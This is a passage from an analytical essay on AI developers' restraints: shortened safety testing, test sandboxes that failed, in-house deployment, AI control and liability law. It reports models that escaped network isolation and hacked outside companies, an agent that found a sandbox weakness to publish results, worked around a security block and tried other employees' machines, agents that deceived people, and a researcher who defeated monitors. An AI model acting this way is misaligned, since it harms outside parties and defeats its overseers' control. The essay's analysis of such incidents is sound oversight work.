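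The time allowed for testing each model shrank, at least at OpenAI. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had recently given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its models. Some evaluators got less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the report relied on eight people familiar with the matter, and the tests had also become less thorough. A current tester quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* thought the company should be "more cautious, not less".

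OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Automation can reasonably make up for a short testing period in a capture-the-flag exercise, since a developer with enough computers can make 300 attempts in an afternoon. It helps less when people have to think of new things to try. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. METR also noted that it had evaluated OpenAI's o3 model that same month in a relatively short time.

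OpenAI's shortening of its testing period is the clearest case of loosening in the history of testing. As the argument would predict, it happened when OpenAI was trying to keep ahead of Google, Meta and xAI, and extra weeks of testing would have lost it sales. OpenAI had never promised a minimum period, so it broke no promise and had nothing to announce. The long testing period is better described as "dropped" than as "replaced by a narrower restraint", because OpenAI did not publish a comparison showing that its automated tests caught as much as the longer ones had. However, the evidence comes mostly from anonymous sources, and OpenAI did not confirm how long it had given each group of testers.

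Public reporting of government tests has also shrunk. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the American centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

### How OpenAI's sandbox failed

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 began when models that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, got past the network isolation around the test machines and reached the internet. OpenAI had not given the models internet access, and it had tested the sandbox beforehand. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the breach on 21 July and described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the benchmark.

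The models' own actions were the main cause of the incident, and the test's design encouraged them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that no model had solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, some of which may have had no known solution. The agents rarely gave up on these 198 tasks. They had found ways to message each other without permission, and 93% of the tasks they discussed during the incident were among the 198.

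OpenAI's own decisions mattered too. It had left off the safeguards it applies to its public products because it wanted to measure the models' full hacking ability. It also had monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run them on these tests. The need for accurate results doesn't explain that decision, since monitoring alone does not lower a test score. OpenAI later calculated that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face.

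The company also missed warnings. In late May, one of its teams noticed forbidden internet access and messages between agents. In early July, security staff dealt with an outage that the agents had caused, but did not realise how far the isolation had already failed, and the hacking tests resumed. Within a week the agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company failed to act on several such signs.

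### The fault that three developers shared

Anthropic, Meta and Google all used tests built or run by Irregular, an AI security firm in Tel Aviv. In each case, a test environment that should have been closed had a working internet connection, so the models did not have to break out to get online. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) also distinguishes the configuration errors at Meta and Anthropic from the breakout at OpenAI.

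OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for the cases it then found. Anthropic announced three on 30 July. In September it added a fourth, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. It also reported that a wider search of about 481 million transcripts had found nothing else as serious. The four incidents involved four Claude models and seven test runs. When Anthropic contacted the first organisations affected, it reached two, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

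Mann reports in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model entered another company's systems and changed something inside them. Meta confirmed the incident to Fortune (2026).

Google's Gemini model entered three companies' systems during a test in May, but Google confirmed this only in September, after a Wall Street Journal report. One of the companies had the same name as the test's fictional target, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. Google said that Gemini had treated the sites as part of the exercise and had stopped before doing further damage, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Google saw no need for a public announcement because, it said, its safety checks had worked as intended. That description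 is generous, given that Gemini broke into three outside companies' systems. Irregular had told the affected laboratories about the fault in late July, so Google could have disclosed its case at about the same time as Anthropic and Meta.

### Configuration error or the model's own conduct

An open connection explains how a model could reach a real company, but not why it attacked one. In July Anthropic thought its incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, caused mostly by the set-up and much less by the models' inclinations. It had told the models they had no internet access, so they could reasonably have mistaken real systems for simulated ones.

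Anthropic withdrew that judgment on 9 September. Its researchers had rerun Claude Mythos 5 from points in the middle of its test, changing the evidence it saw each time. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed individual pieces of the original evidence to fresh copies of the model, without the preceding context, and these copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Anthropic decided that the model had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

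An incident at Britain's AI Security Institute supports the second view. The testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, to match the tools a real attacker would have. When the model failed at its simulated task, it tried to attack a real software project and put pressure on its maintainer. The attack failed. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the test from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs. Three other models did so in 0% to 13% of runs. Such a large difference under similar conditions must come mainly from the models.

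In October 2026, American agencies published voluntary practices for handling control incidents, which they define as cases where an AI agent takes significant "uninstructed" action that compromises its operator's limits. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that the agencies' examples include an agent exploiting a weakness that human error introduced. By that standard, both the model and whoever left the connection open can be at fault.

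| Tester | Boundary that failed | Cause | What the tester or its partner did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Network isolation | The models' own action, on tests without live monitoring | Stopped the tests, deactivated the main model, made monitoring compulsory |
| Anthropic | A connection that should have been closed | Configuration error, then the models' own action | Stopped all hacking tests, added live blocking, set rules for partners |
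| Meta | A connection that should have been closed | Configuration error, then the model's own action | Irregular fixed the fault |
| Google | A connection that should have been closed | Configuration error, then the model's own action | Changed its testing process with Irregular |
| AI Security Institute | The limits of the task, with internet access open on purpose | The testers' choice, then the model's own action | Paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access |

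Google does not regard Gemini's conduct as misalignment, as Moon (2026) notes in *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. METR (2026) did an initial scan of its own evaluations and found no evidence that any agent had hacked an outside party.

### The halts in testing

Anthropic stopped all its hacking evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had been relying largely on the configuration of the test environment as its single layer of defence. The company built a program that watches each run, blocks attempts to escape or to use unexpected internet access, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked outside testers to check before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed, to tell the model which targets are off limits,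 and to confirm that each task has a solution. By 31 August, both its internal and external hacking evaluations were running again.

OpenAI began stopping its ExploitGym runs on 19 July, when a security alert led it to investigate. It later required monitoring of the model's reasoning in every evaluation that gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. (The company's pauses in training were a separate and more expensive measure.)

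The British institute, which reported its incident in August, took longer and could resume most of its testing only around the start of October, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By then it had restricted internet access, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered the design of its tests.

These halts show that developers will stop a risky activity after it has harmed outsiders, which is a fairly low standard. They also cost less than halting sales, although developers that need test results before releasing a model may lose some time. Governments wanted more testing that summer. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reports that the White House completed a voluntary framework for such tests in early August, weeks after the breach at Hugging Face.

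### Which of these causes the loosening argument predicts

The loosening argument is about limits that an operator chooses to relax, so it predicts the cut in OpenAI's testing time much better than it predicts the breaches. Nobody at Anthropic, Meta or Google stood to profit from a connection they did not know was open. OpenAI's breach is closer to the escapes that early writers on boxed AI worried about.

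Competition may still have contributed indirectly, since a company in a hurry checks less. California's attorney general makes a similar claim in a lawsuit against OpenAI, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. He counts 80 incidents of "loss of control" and blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The court has yet to test these allegations. They are consistent with OpenAI's decision to restart its tests in July before it understood the earlier warnings, but poor communication between teams would explain that decision equally well.

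Anthropic's account of spring 2026 makes haste a less convincing explanation in its own case. That April it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features, an expensive step for a company in a race. But Anthropic says it overlooked evaluations, particularly those that outside companies ran. Outsiders will soon be better able to check this account. METR is investigating the incidents with wide access to transcripts and staff. In October Anthropic also gave six METR employees access to its systems much like that of its own risk assessors, as CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports, and METR can publish its findings without prior approval.

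Only the British institute deliberately opened a boundary, on the grounds that a sealed sandbox makes a hacking test less realistic. The institute has no products or competitors, so the usefulness premise applies even without a profit motive. The pressure to open boundaries will continue as long as testers want to know what a model could do in the real world. Anthropic's new rules for its partners block internet access by default but allow exceptions for tests that need it, provided that the testers can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its task.

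## Limits on use inside the company, and AI control

A frontier developer's own staff are often the first to use a new model after testing. Internal deployment is the use of a model by its developer's employees and systems, before public release or without one. Staff may have the model write software, analyse experiments, produce training data or check other models. The developer can restrain this use by limiting who has access to the model, what it may change, and how long it may run before a person looks at the results.

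Definitions of internal deployment differ on whether to include models that the company also sells. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from the testing organisation Apollo Research, counts only systems that nobody outside the company can use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) counts any model that does privileged work for its developer, such as AI research or maintaining core systems. Under the narrower definition, a model stops counting once it is released, although the company's engineers may keep using it with far more access than any customer has.

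### Why in-house use is the hardest test

A limit on a product costs the developer money indirectly, when customers go elsewhere. A developer that uses its own model in-house benefits immediately from a looser limit. If engineers let an agent change code overnight without asking for approval, they have the finished work in the morning.

The work can also be very valuable. Stix and colleagues describe AI researchers as the scarcest and most expensive workers a frontier developer has. A company that automated their work could build its next model sooner, use that model to speed up the one after, and pull further ahead of its rivals. Such a runaway lead is still a forecast, but developers already rely heavily on their own models. In 2024 Google generated more than a quarter of its new code with AI, and Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, report that Dario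 Amodei put the share at Anthropic at about 90% a year later. (Anthropic's own figure for May 2026 was over 80% of merged code, so these shares probably depend on what a company counts.)

Outsiders can see very little of how a developer uses AI internally. A public product draws user complaints, tests by researchers and press coverage. Kwon and Casper point out that an in-house system produces none of these signals, so the public learns only what the company chooses to disclose about it. Concern for reputation, which may have helped keep Google out of face recognition, is therefore a weaker restraint on internal use. Secrecy also weakens restraint between rivals, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

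Few rules apply either, because lawmakers wrote most AI rules for products that reach a market.

A developer that keeps a model from the public may lose chatbot business, but using the model in-house can give it an advantage in the race to build the next one. Anthropic limited outside access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking abilities, but its own staff used the model widely and reported that it made them four times as productive on average, according to Charnock and colleagues. Stix and colleagues expect that developers may one day stop selling their best systems so that rivals cannot use them. One company, Safe Superintelligence, says it will have only one product, a safe superintelligence, which implies that it would keep every earlier system to itself.

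Stix and colleagues think that developers have less reason to invest in the safety of in-house systems than in the safety of products. That is probably true of filters that protect strangers from harmful answers. It is less convincing for limits that stop an agent from deleting a colleague's files or spoiling a training run. An in-house agent works on the company's own code and machines, so the company is the first to suffer when the agent goes wrong.

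### Fewer restrictions than the public version

Kwon and Casper find that in-house versions of AI models often carry fewer restrictions than public ones. Their main example is the "helpful-only" model, which a developer trains to comply with any request and uses for research. Unlike customers' chatbots, in-house systems may also be able to read private code, start training runs and use other AI systems. Some employees can rewrite the systems' standing instructions.

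There is better evidence that such versions exist than there is about how common they are or what they are used for. Nine months earlier, Stix and colleagues had called weaker in-house safeguards plausible and noted that there was no public evidence either way. Some of the difference in safeguards is reasonable, because the company knows who its employees are and researchers measuring what a model can do need a version that does not refuse.

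The loosening argument applies to limits that a developer sets on in-house use and later has a reason to drop, so it doesn't cover research models that never had filters. The limit most likely to fit is human review. Stix and colleagues describe review by an engineer as the best current practice for code written by AI, but they expect there to be too much code for engineers to review. Suppose a team spends a fifth of its time checking changes and AI then quadruples the number of changes. Checking them all with the same care would take four-fifths of its time. The human overseer, Gwern's bottleneck, would then be slowing the developer's own research, and the people waiting for the results would have the authority to remove the check.

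### What companies state and what outsiders have checked

Developers describe several limits on in-house use. Anthropic requires two people to approve certain kinds of access to its model weights, and OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff. Several companies monitor their agents, and Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its models.

Other disclosures show that a company uses its models in-house but not how closely it supervises them. Charnock and colleagues cite, for example, OpenAI's statement that its researchers used its programming tool Codex to monitor and debug the training of new Codex versions. They would like developers to disclose how long their models run without human direction, what share of changes to the training process an expert reviews, which uses are forbidden, and roughly how many employees have access. They concede that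 such disclosures could also intensify a race between developers, since a company that learns a rival has moved computing power to in-house research may do the same. They therefore suggest publishing summaries and giving the details to regulators or trusted outsiders.

In May 2026, the testing group METR published the broadest outside check so far, which assessed the risk of a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the group had access to the most capable in-house models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to unpublished information about how the companies used them.

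METR concluded that in-house agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running despite a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish the work or appear to have finished it. However, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain lasting power outside artificial tests.

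The companies' monitoring had caught many cases of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied. METR tested part of Anthropic's monitoring of agents itself, rather than relying only on what the company told it. David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks inside the company trying to defeat the monitors. He disabled or fooled them with modest effort and found several new weaknesses. METR thinks it would be very hard for current models to do the same, because monitors can read a model's written reasoning but could not read Rein's private notes. If they had been able to, they would have caught him almost at once.

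| Limit or disclosure | Company | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Two-person approval for some access to weights | Anthropic | The company's own account |
| Safety review before staff use | OpenAI | The company's own account |
| Monitoring of in-house agents | Anthropic | METR's three-week test of part of the system |
| Monitoring of in-house agents | Google, Meta, OpenAI | METR's assessment, which drew on information from the companies |
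| Published risk reports | Anthropic | METR's reviews, which used internal documents and staff answers for at least one report |

METR does not accept payment for this work, though companies give it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *Featured Research*. It also depends on the companies to give it access again. A single assessment cannot show whether in-house limits last, but METR says it could repeat the exercise periodically. Repeated assessments would be the first outside record of whether developers tighten or relax these limits as their models improve.

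### How OpenAI paused and restored a long-running model

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) describes the best-documented in-house restraint, a pause in OpenAI's internal use of a general-purpose model that could work on its own for very long periods. About two months before publication, OpenAI had announced that it had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. OpenAI gave some staff monitored access to the model, which then misbehaved in ways that the tests before deployment had not caught.

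In one case, OpenAI had the model compete in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to report the result only on the company's internal messaging system, but the contest's instructions asked participants to submit results on the public site GitHub. Earlier models had given up when they found GitHub blocked, but this one spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one and published the result.

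OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it. Six successive records in the contest cited it, and a Claude model produced one of them. The damage was small, but OpenAI could not undo the leak of its research.

In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it had been given. When a security program blocked its first attempt, the model worked around it and openly said so. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so OpenAI decided that checking one action at a time was no longer enough.

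OpenAI withdrew the model from in-house use and made four changes:

1. It turned the incidents into new tests.
2. It trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks, because the model had been losing track of them.
3. It built a monitor that follows a whole session, can pause it, and alerts the employee in charge.
4. It made it easier for employees to see what the model had done.

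OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model tried without good reason to log in to other employees' machines. The attempt failed, but another company might well have rated it more severe.

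OpenAI restored limited access several weeks before it published the post, and wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards since. The day after publishing the post, it disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. That attack came from an unmonitored hacking test, so it does not contradict the claim about staff use. But OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards for one kind of in-house activity and left a more dangerous one uncovered.

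The pause is good evidence that something can offset the gain from loosening a restraint. OpenAI had a model that could do original mathematics, its staff wanted to use it, and hardly anyone outside the company would have known if it had not paused. The offset was probably self-interest, since a model that publishes its owner's research and hunts for passwords is a liability to the company that uses it. OpenAI did not give the dates of the pause, so how much it lost by pausing is unclear. The public heard about the pause only after OpenAI had a solution to report, and a company that noticed the same problems and did nothing would have had no reason to publish a post.

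Whether the restraint lasts depends on two details of the new system. When the monitor stops a session, the employee running it can continue if the alarm seems false, and that employee usually wants the work done. OpenAI also says that it made the first version deliberately conservative and has been adjusting it to interrupt less often without weakening it. These adjustments are sensible if most alarms are false, but they could also gradually loosen the restraint, and only OpenAI has the figures that would show whether this is happening.

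### Duties in California and the European Union

California has the most explicit rules on in-house use, in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the law also known as the Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The strictest duties apply to developers that have used more than 10^26 calculations to train a model and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The safety framework that such a developer must publish and follow has to cover three points about in-house use:

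- how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to use a model "extensively internally";
- how it protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering, by insiders as well as outsiders;
- how it manages catastrophic risk from in-house use, including the risk that a model gets round human oversight.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, the developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its assessments of such risks from in-house use.

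The law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to escape control, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's long-running model mostly caused small embarrassments and was open about at least some of its actions, so the law probably did not require a report and certainly did not require a pause.

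Kwon and Casper identify several weaknesses in the law. It does not define "extensively", so a developer can decide for itself when experimental use becomes extensive. An in-house model can change every day through further training and new tools, while the state receives only a summary every few months. The state does not receive the test results behind the summary and cannot independently verify it. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects certain employees who report dangers. Those employees may be the state's best source of information. New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, adds a register of large developers and a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, but Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection for employees in it.

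The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is, according to CSET, voluntary guidance on complying with the EU's AI Act. The Commission says the safety chapter applies only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. A company that signs this chapter promises to continue developing, selling or using a model only if it has found the model's most serious risks acceptable. This is stricter than California's law, which requires a company to describe its approach to in-house use but sets no level of risk at which it must stop. However, each company largely writes its own criteria for acceptable risk.

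The code also asks signatories to plan for threats from insiders. Two months before it was published, Anthropic dropped the requirement that its ASL-3 security stop theft by sophisticated insiders. The code would not necessarily prevent such a change, because each company defines which attackers its security is meant to withstand.

Signatories must also report to the EU's AI Office on how they have used a model, including to develop, supervise or test other models. But the report is due before the model goes on the market, so a model that never goes on the market may not need one. Kwon and Casper conclude that, for such a model, regulators would mainly see the company's general safety framework and any reports of serious incidents.

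In *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), Matteo Pistillo, who also worked on the Apollo primer, calls it an open question whether the Act covers purely in-house use. The argument for coverage starts from the Act's definition of "putting into service", which includes supplying a system for the provider's "own use". But the Act exempts systems that a company builds and uses solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think that using AI to speed up the development of commercial models should not qualify for this exemption, but their reading is untested.

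These rules make in-house use slightly more visible and give a developer's safety staff a legal reason to insist on a review. They have much less effect on what the developer gains by loosening a limit.

### AI control

Researchers in AI control try to reduce that gain with safeguards that are supposed to work even if the model is not trustworthy. Familiar examples are monitoring an agent's work and limiting its access. Most other safety research aims to make the model itself reliable, for example by training it to follow its instructions. Control researchers assume that this may have failed without anyone noticing, and ask how a company could still use the model without serious harm.

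Assuming that a model can't be trusted suits in-house use, where an agent may work on the code of its own successor. Confidence in a system's safety is a common reason for lifting limits, and Sotala listed it among the motives for setting an AI free. A company that has planned for that confidence to be mistaken has less reason to drop a safeguard when a model behaves well for a few months.

Control research also addresses the first premise of the argument for loosening restraints, that they make a system less useful. If a safeguard adds almost no delay or expense and barely affects quality, its operator gains almost nothing by removing it. Control researchers therefore look for safeguards that are effective and also practical enough to keep. Anthropic's filters against weapons questions show that a safeguard can become much less burdensome, although those filters guard against users rather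 than the model. OpenAI's extra monitoring after the Hugging Face break-in was still expensive in the summer of 2026.

Monitoring can lose its effect even when it barely limits a model's usefulness. Staff have to read the alerts and act on them, and those who have seen many false alarms will be tempted to dismiss the next one. Monitoring also depends on how models currently work. METR found that the most advanced models have to reason in ordinary language to solve hard problems, which lets a monitor follow what they are doing. If a developer could build a more capable model that didn't reason this way, it would again have to choose between usefulness and restraint.

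Policy documents have adopted the idea of AI control more often than the term. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against a misbehaving model as well as against malicious users. California requires every large developer to plan for models that get round oversight, and the European Commission's code lists, as an example of a suitable measure, defences against a model that undermines other safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute introduced live monitoring of its own tests in 2026, after a model attacked a real software project. This is control in practice, though the institute adopted it to make its testing safe, not as a rule for developers. In 2025, Stix and colleagues recommended that developers extend their safety frameworks to in-house use. Before staff use a model, they wrote, developers should test whether it might secretly pursue its own goals and whether the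 company could control it if it did.

The control measures that protect a company from its own model do little to stop the company from using that model against others. Stix and colleagues also worry that a few people with exclusive use of a very capable system could gain enormous economic and political power without outsiders noticing. To reduce that danger, they recommend setting rules on which employees may use the most advanced systems and for what, creating a board to supervise in-house deployment, and sharing key information with governments. Cheaper technology will not make these limits easier to keep, because the limits restrict the managers who would have to enforce them.

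## Why some restraints lasted and others did not

Developers kept five of the nineteen restraints in this table, dropped seven, and replaced five with narrower ones. One ended as planned, and the status of another is unclear. The last column gives the month of the latest evidence or, for a restraint that has ended, the month it ended.

| Restraint | Start | Pressure met | Outcome | Last check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
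| Google's refusal to sell face recognition | December 2018 | Passes all five tests | Kept | March 2026 |
| OpenAI's closed weights for its best models | June 2020 | Rivals published theirs, but OpenAI earned money by keeping its own | Kept | August 2025 |
| Anthropic's filters against weapons questions | May 2025 | Computing costs, almost no lost customers | Kept | January 2026 |
| Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers | September 2025 | Several hundred million dollars in sales, by its own estimate | Kept | February 2026 |
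| Anthropic's two limits on military use | Before 2026 | Passes all five tests, for nine months | Kept | November 2026 |
| OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 | February 2019 | Hardly any, since the model was free | Ended as planned | November 2019 |
| OpenAI's waiting list for GPT-3 | June 2020 | A rival opened sign-up to anyone | Replaced by a narrower one | November 2021 |
| Meta's withdrawal of face recognition | November 2021 | No rival network drew users away | Replaced by a narrower one | September 2026 |
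| OpenAI's waiting list for DALL·E 2 | April 2022 | A rival published its model | Replaced by a narrower one | September 2022 |
| OpenAI's limit on voice cloning | Late 2022 | Passes all five tests | Replaced by a narrower one | October 2026 |
| OpenAI's ban on military use | Before 2024 | Demand from the Pentagon | Replaced by a narrower one | November 2026 |
| Google's pledge against AI for weapons | June 2018 | Rivals sold to the US military for years | Dropped | February 2025 |
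| OpenAI's review of every application | June 2020 | A rival open to anyone for 15 months | Dropped | November 2022 |
| Google's withholding of LaMDA | May 2021 | ChatGPT; fails the fifth test | Dropped | March 2023 |
| OpenAI's refusal to depict public figures | April 2022 | xAI offered such pictures for seven months | Dropped | March 2025 |
| OpenAI's long testing before release | August 2022 | A race with Google, Meta and xAI | Dropped | April 2025 |
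| Microsoft's cap on Bing conversations | February 2023 | ChatGPT; fails the fifth test | Dropped | October 2024 |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | September 2023 | Close rivals, though no model ever triggered it | Dropped | February 2026 |
| OpenAI's refusal to name people in photographs | 2023 | Blind users, with no better offer elsewhere | Unclear | October 2025 |

These counts are not a survival rate, because the sample consists mostly of announced restraints. The restraints' ages are more informative. At least five of the seven dropped restraints had lasted about two years or longer, and Google's weapons pledge had lasted more than six. Three of the five kept restraints had been in force, or under serious pressure, for less than a year at the last check. Only Google's refusal to sell face recognition and OpenAI's closed weights have lasted longer than most of the dropped restraints.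 Any explanation of what makes a restraint last therefore depends mainly on those two cases, and to a lesser extent on the limit on voice cloning.

### Profit, cost and narrow demand

Profit only partly explains which restraints lasted. Keeping model weights closed made developers money, and that restraint lasted. But Google kept refusing to sell face recognition, though it earned nothing by doing so, and Microsoft began raising its cap on conversation length after four days, even though the cap saved computing power.

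A restraint might also last because it places little burden on the developer. Anthropic's weapons filters fit this explanation, especially since the company reduced their computing overhead to about 1%. Its promise to pause does not fit, because the company withdrew the promise before it had interrupted any work. The burden Anthropic expected may have mattered more than the burden it had borne, but outsiders cannot measure that. Anthropic's limits on military use also count against the explanation, because the company kept them despite losses that it puts in the billions.

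A restraint costs a company little when few customers want what it blocks. This explains fairly well why OpenAI could refuse to name people in photographs, since the disappointed customers were mainly blind users who had no better alternative. It doesn't explain why Microsoft removed the Bing cap, which inconvenienced only a small minority of users. It also doesn't explain what happened with military work, which has very few customers, one of them with an enormous budget. How much customers can spend, or how loudly they can complain, seems to matter more than how many there are.

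### When markets and regulation reward safety

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives a more general account that includes law, reputation and competition. All three worked at OpenAI, and they published the paper midway through the GPT-2 release. They asked why a company that cared only about profit would make its products safe. They did not believe that real companies are like this, but assumed it to study a bad case, and warned that treating companies as if they cared only about profit can make it true.

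If buyers can tell how safe a product is and prefer safer ones, they will avoid an unsafe product or pay less for it. Releasing an unsafe product also damages its maker's reputation, which matters if the maker expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years. Liability law adds the cost of lawsuits, and regulation adds penalties. If these all work well, the maker bears the cost of the harm its product does and spends roughly as much on safety as society would want.

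Askell and colleagues thought these incentives were weaker in AI than in most industries, for several reasons. Buyers can't inspect a complex model, and its developer may be overconfident about it. Much of the harm falls on people who never bought the product. Regulators have trouble judging the risk and may be too strict or too lax, and a company that dislikes one country's rules can move. If AI advanced in a sudden leap, a developer could gain a huge advantage before customers or courts could react.

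Competition then weakens whatever incentive is left. As in the 2013 race model, each team that cuts precautions gives the others a reason to cut theirs. Drug companies also gain by being first, but they do not usually compete by skipping safety work. According to the paper, this is because regulation, liability and market forces have raised the "bottom" in that industry to a level most people accept.

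The erosion depends on an advantage to being first, which Askell and colleagues admit may not exist. A company that enters a market late can copy the leader's research and see how customers and regulators respond. They also list five conditions under which competitors are more likely to cooperate on safety:

- The developers trust each other.
- They all gain a lot if everyone cooperates.
- A developer loses little if it cooperates and the others do not.
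- A developer gains little by cheating on the others.
- They all lose a lot if everyone cheats.

Anthropic kept its filters on weapons questions but withdrew its promise to pause. Only the filters meet the condition that a company loses little when others do not cooperate. A company has to pay for some extra computing to run them, whereas it loses its place at the frontier if it pauses alone.

The account explains restraints on face recognition and voice cloning less well. With both technologies, the harm falls mostly on people who are not the developer's customers, so markets should do little to restrain the developer. The paper uses the example of face recognition, which Microsoft said in 2018 should be regulated. Askell and colleagues explain that safeguards against misuse may cost a company more than they return if nobody can hold it liable. Yet Google's refusal to sell face recognition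 and OpenAI's limit on voice cloning are among the longest-lasting restraints in the table. The account could still hold if the law had already made this kind of harm expensive for developers.

### What biometric privacy law can cost

Some American states require companies to get a person's consent before collecting measurements of their body. Illinois has done so since 2008 under its Biometric Information Privacy Act, which covers fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of the face, hand or eye, and lets the people affected sue. Under the act's damages section, *740 ILCS 14/20*, someone who wins can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or actual damages if those are greater. The company may also have to pay the winner's legal fees.

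For a while, the possible total was far larger than these amounts suggest. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held that every scan was a separate violation, and noted that this could lead to "annihilative liability". The legislature changed the rule in August 2024. Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026), a law firm note, explains that repeated collection by the same method now counts as one violation per person. On 1 April 2026 a federal appeals court applied the change to lawsuits already under way.

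A company that negligently scanned the faces of a million Illinois residents ten times each, without consent, could owe up to $10 billion under the 2023 reading and up to $1 billion under the new rule. Judges can award less.

Meta has paid the most under laws of this kind. In 2021 a judge approved a $650 million settlement with Facebook users in Illinois, according to ABC News' *Meta agrees to $1.4B settlement with Texas in privacy lawsuit*. In July 2024 the Texas Attorney General announced the $1.4 billion settlement, which Meta will pay over five years, for face data it had collected in Texas without consent since 2011.

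The timing fits the legal explanation quite well. Meta shut its system down in the year of the Illinois settlement, and when it brought face recognition back, it chose uses that protect the person scanned. But the Illinois law was already three years old when Facebook introduced the feature, and the company ran it for a decade. The size of the settlement, rather than the law itself, apparently changed Meta's behaviour.

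xAI's voice cloning shows how narrowly a developer can respond to one state's law. The documentation for xAI's *Custom Voices*, updated in October 2026, offers the service everywhere in the United States except Illinois. xAI gives no reason, but the state's rules on voiceprints are the obvious candidate. Google could have done the same with face recognition, selling it everywhere else and leaving Illinois out. It refused all customers everywhere, while Amazon and Microsoft sold face identification under the same American laws. The law may have contributed to Google's decision but can't explain most of it.

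The reason for OpenAI's consent check for cloned voices is harder to identify, because both a cautious engineer and a lawyer would want a recording of the speaker agreeing.

### Why the same law deters some companies less

The threat of a lawsuit is more likely to hold a company back if the company has more to lose. A company that cares only about expected profit will lift a restraint if the extra yearly profit is greater than the yearly chance of a damaging lawsuit or scandal multiplied by the resulting loss. Suppose, with invented figures, that lifting the restraint would earn $20 million a year and a lawsuit or scandal would cost $1 billion. The company would lift the restraint if the yearly chance were below 2%. A start-up worth $50 million can't lose more than $50 million, so for the same gain it would lift the restraint at any chance below 40%.

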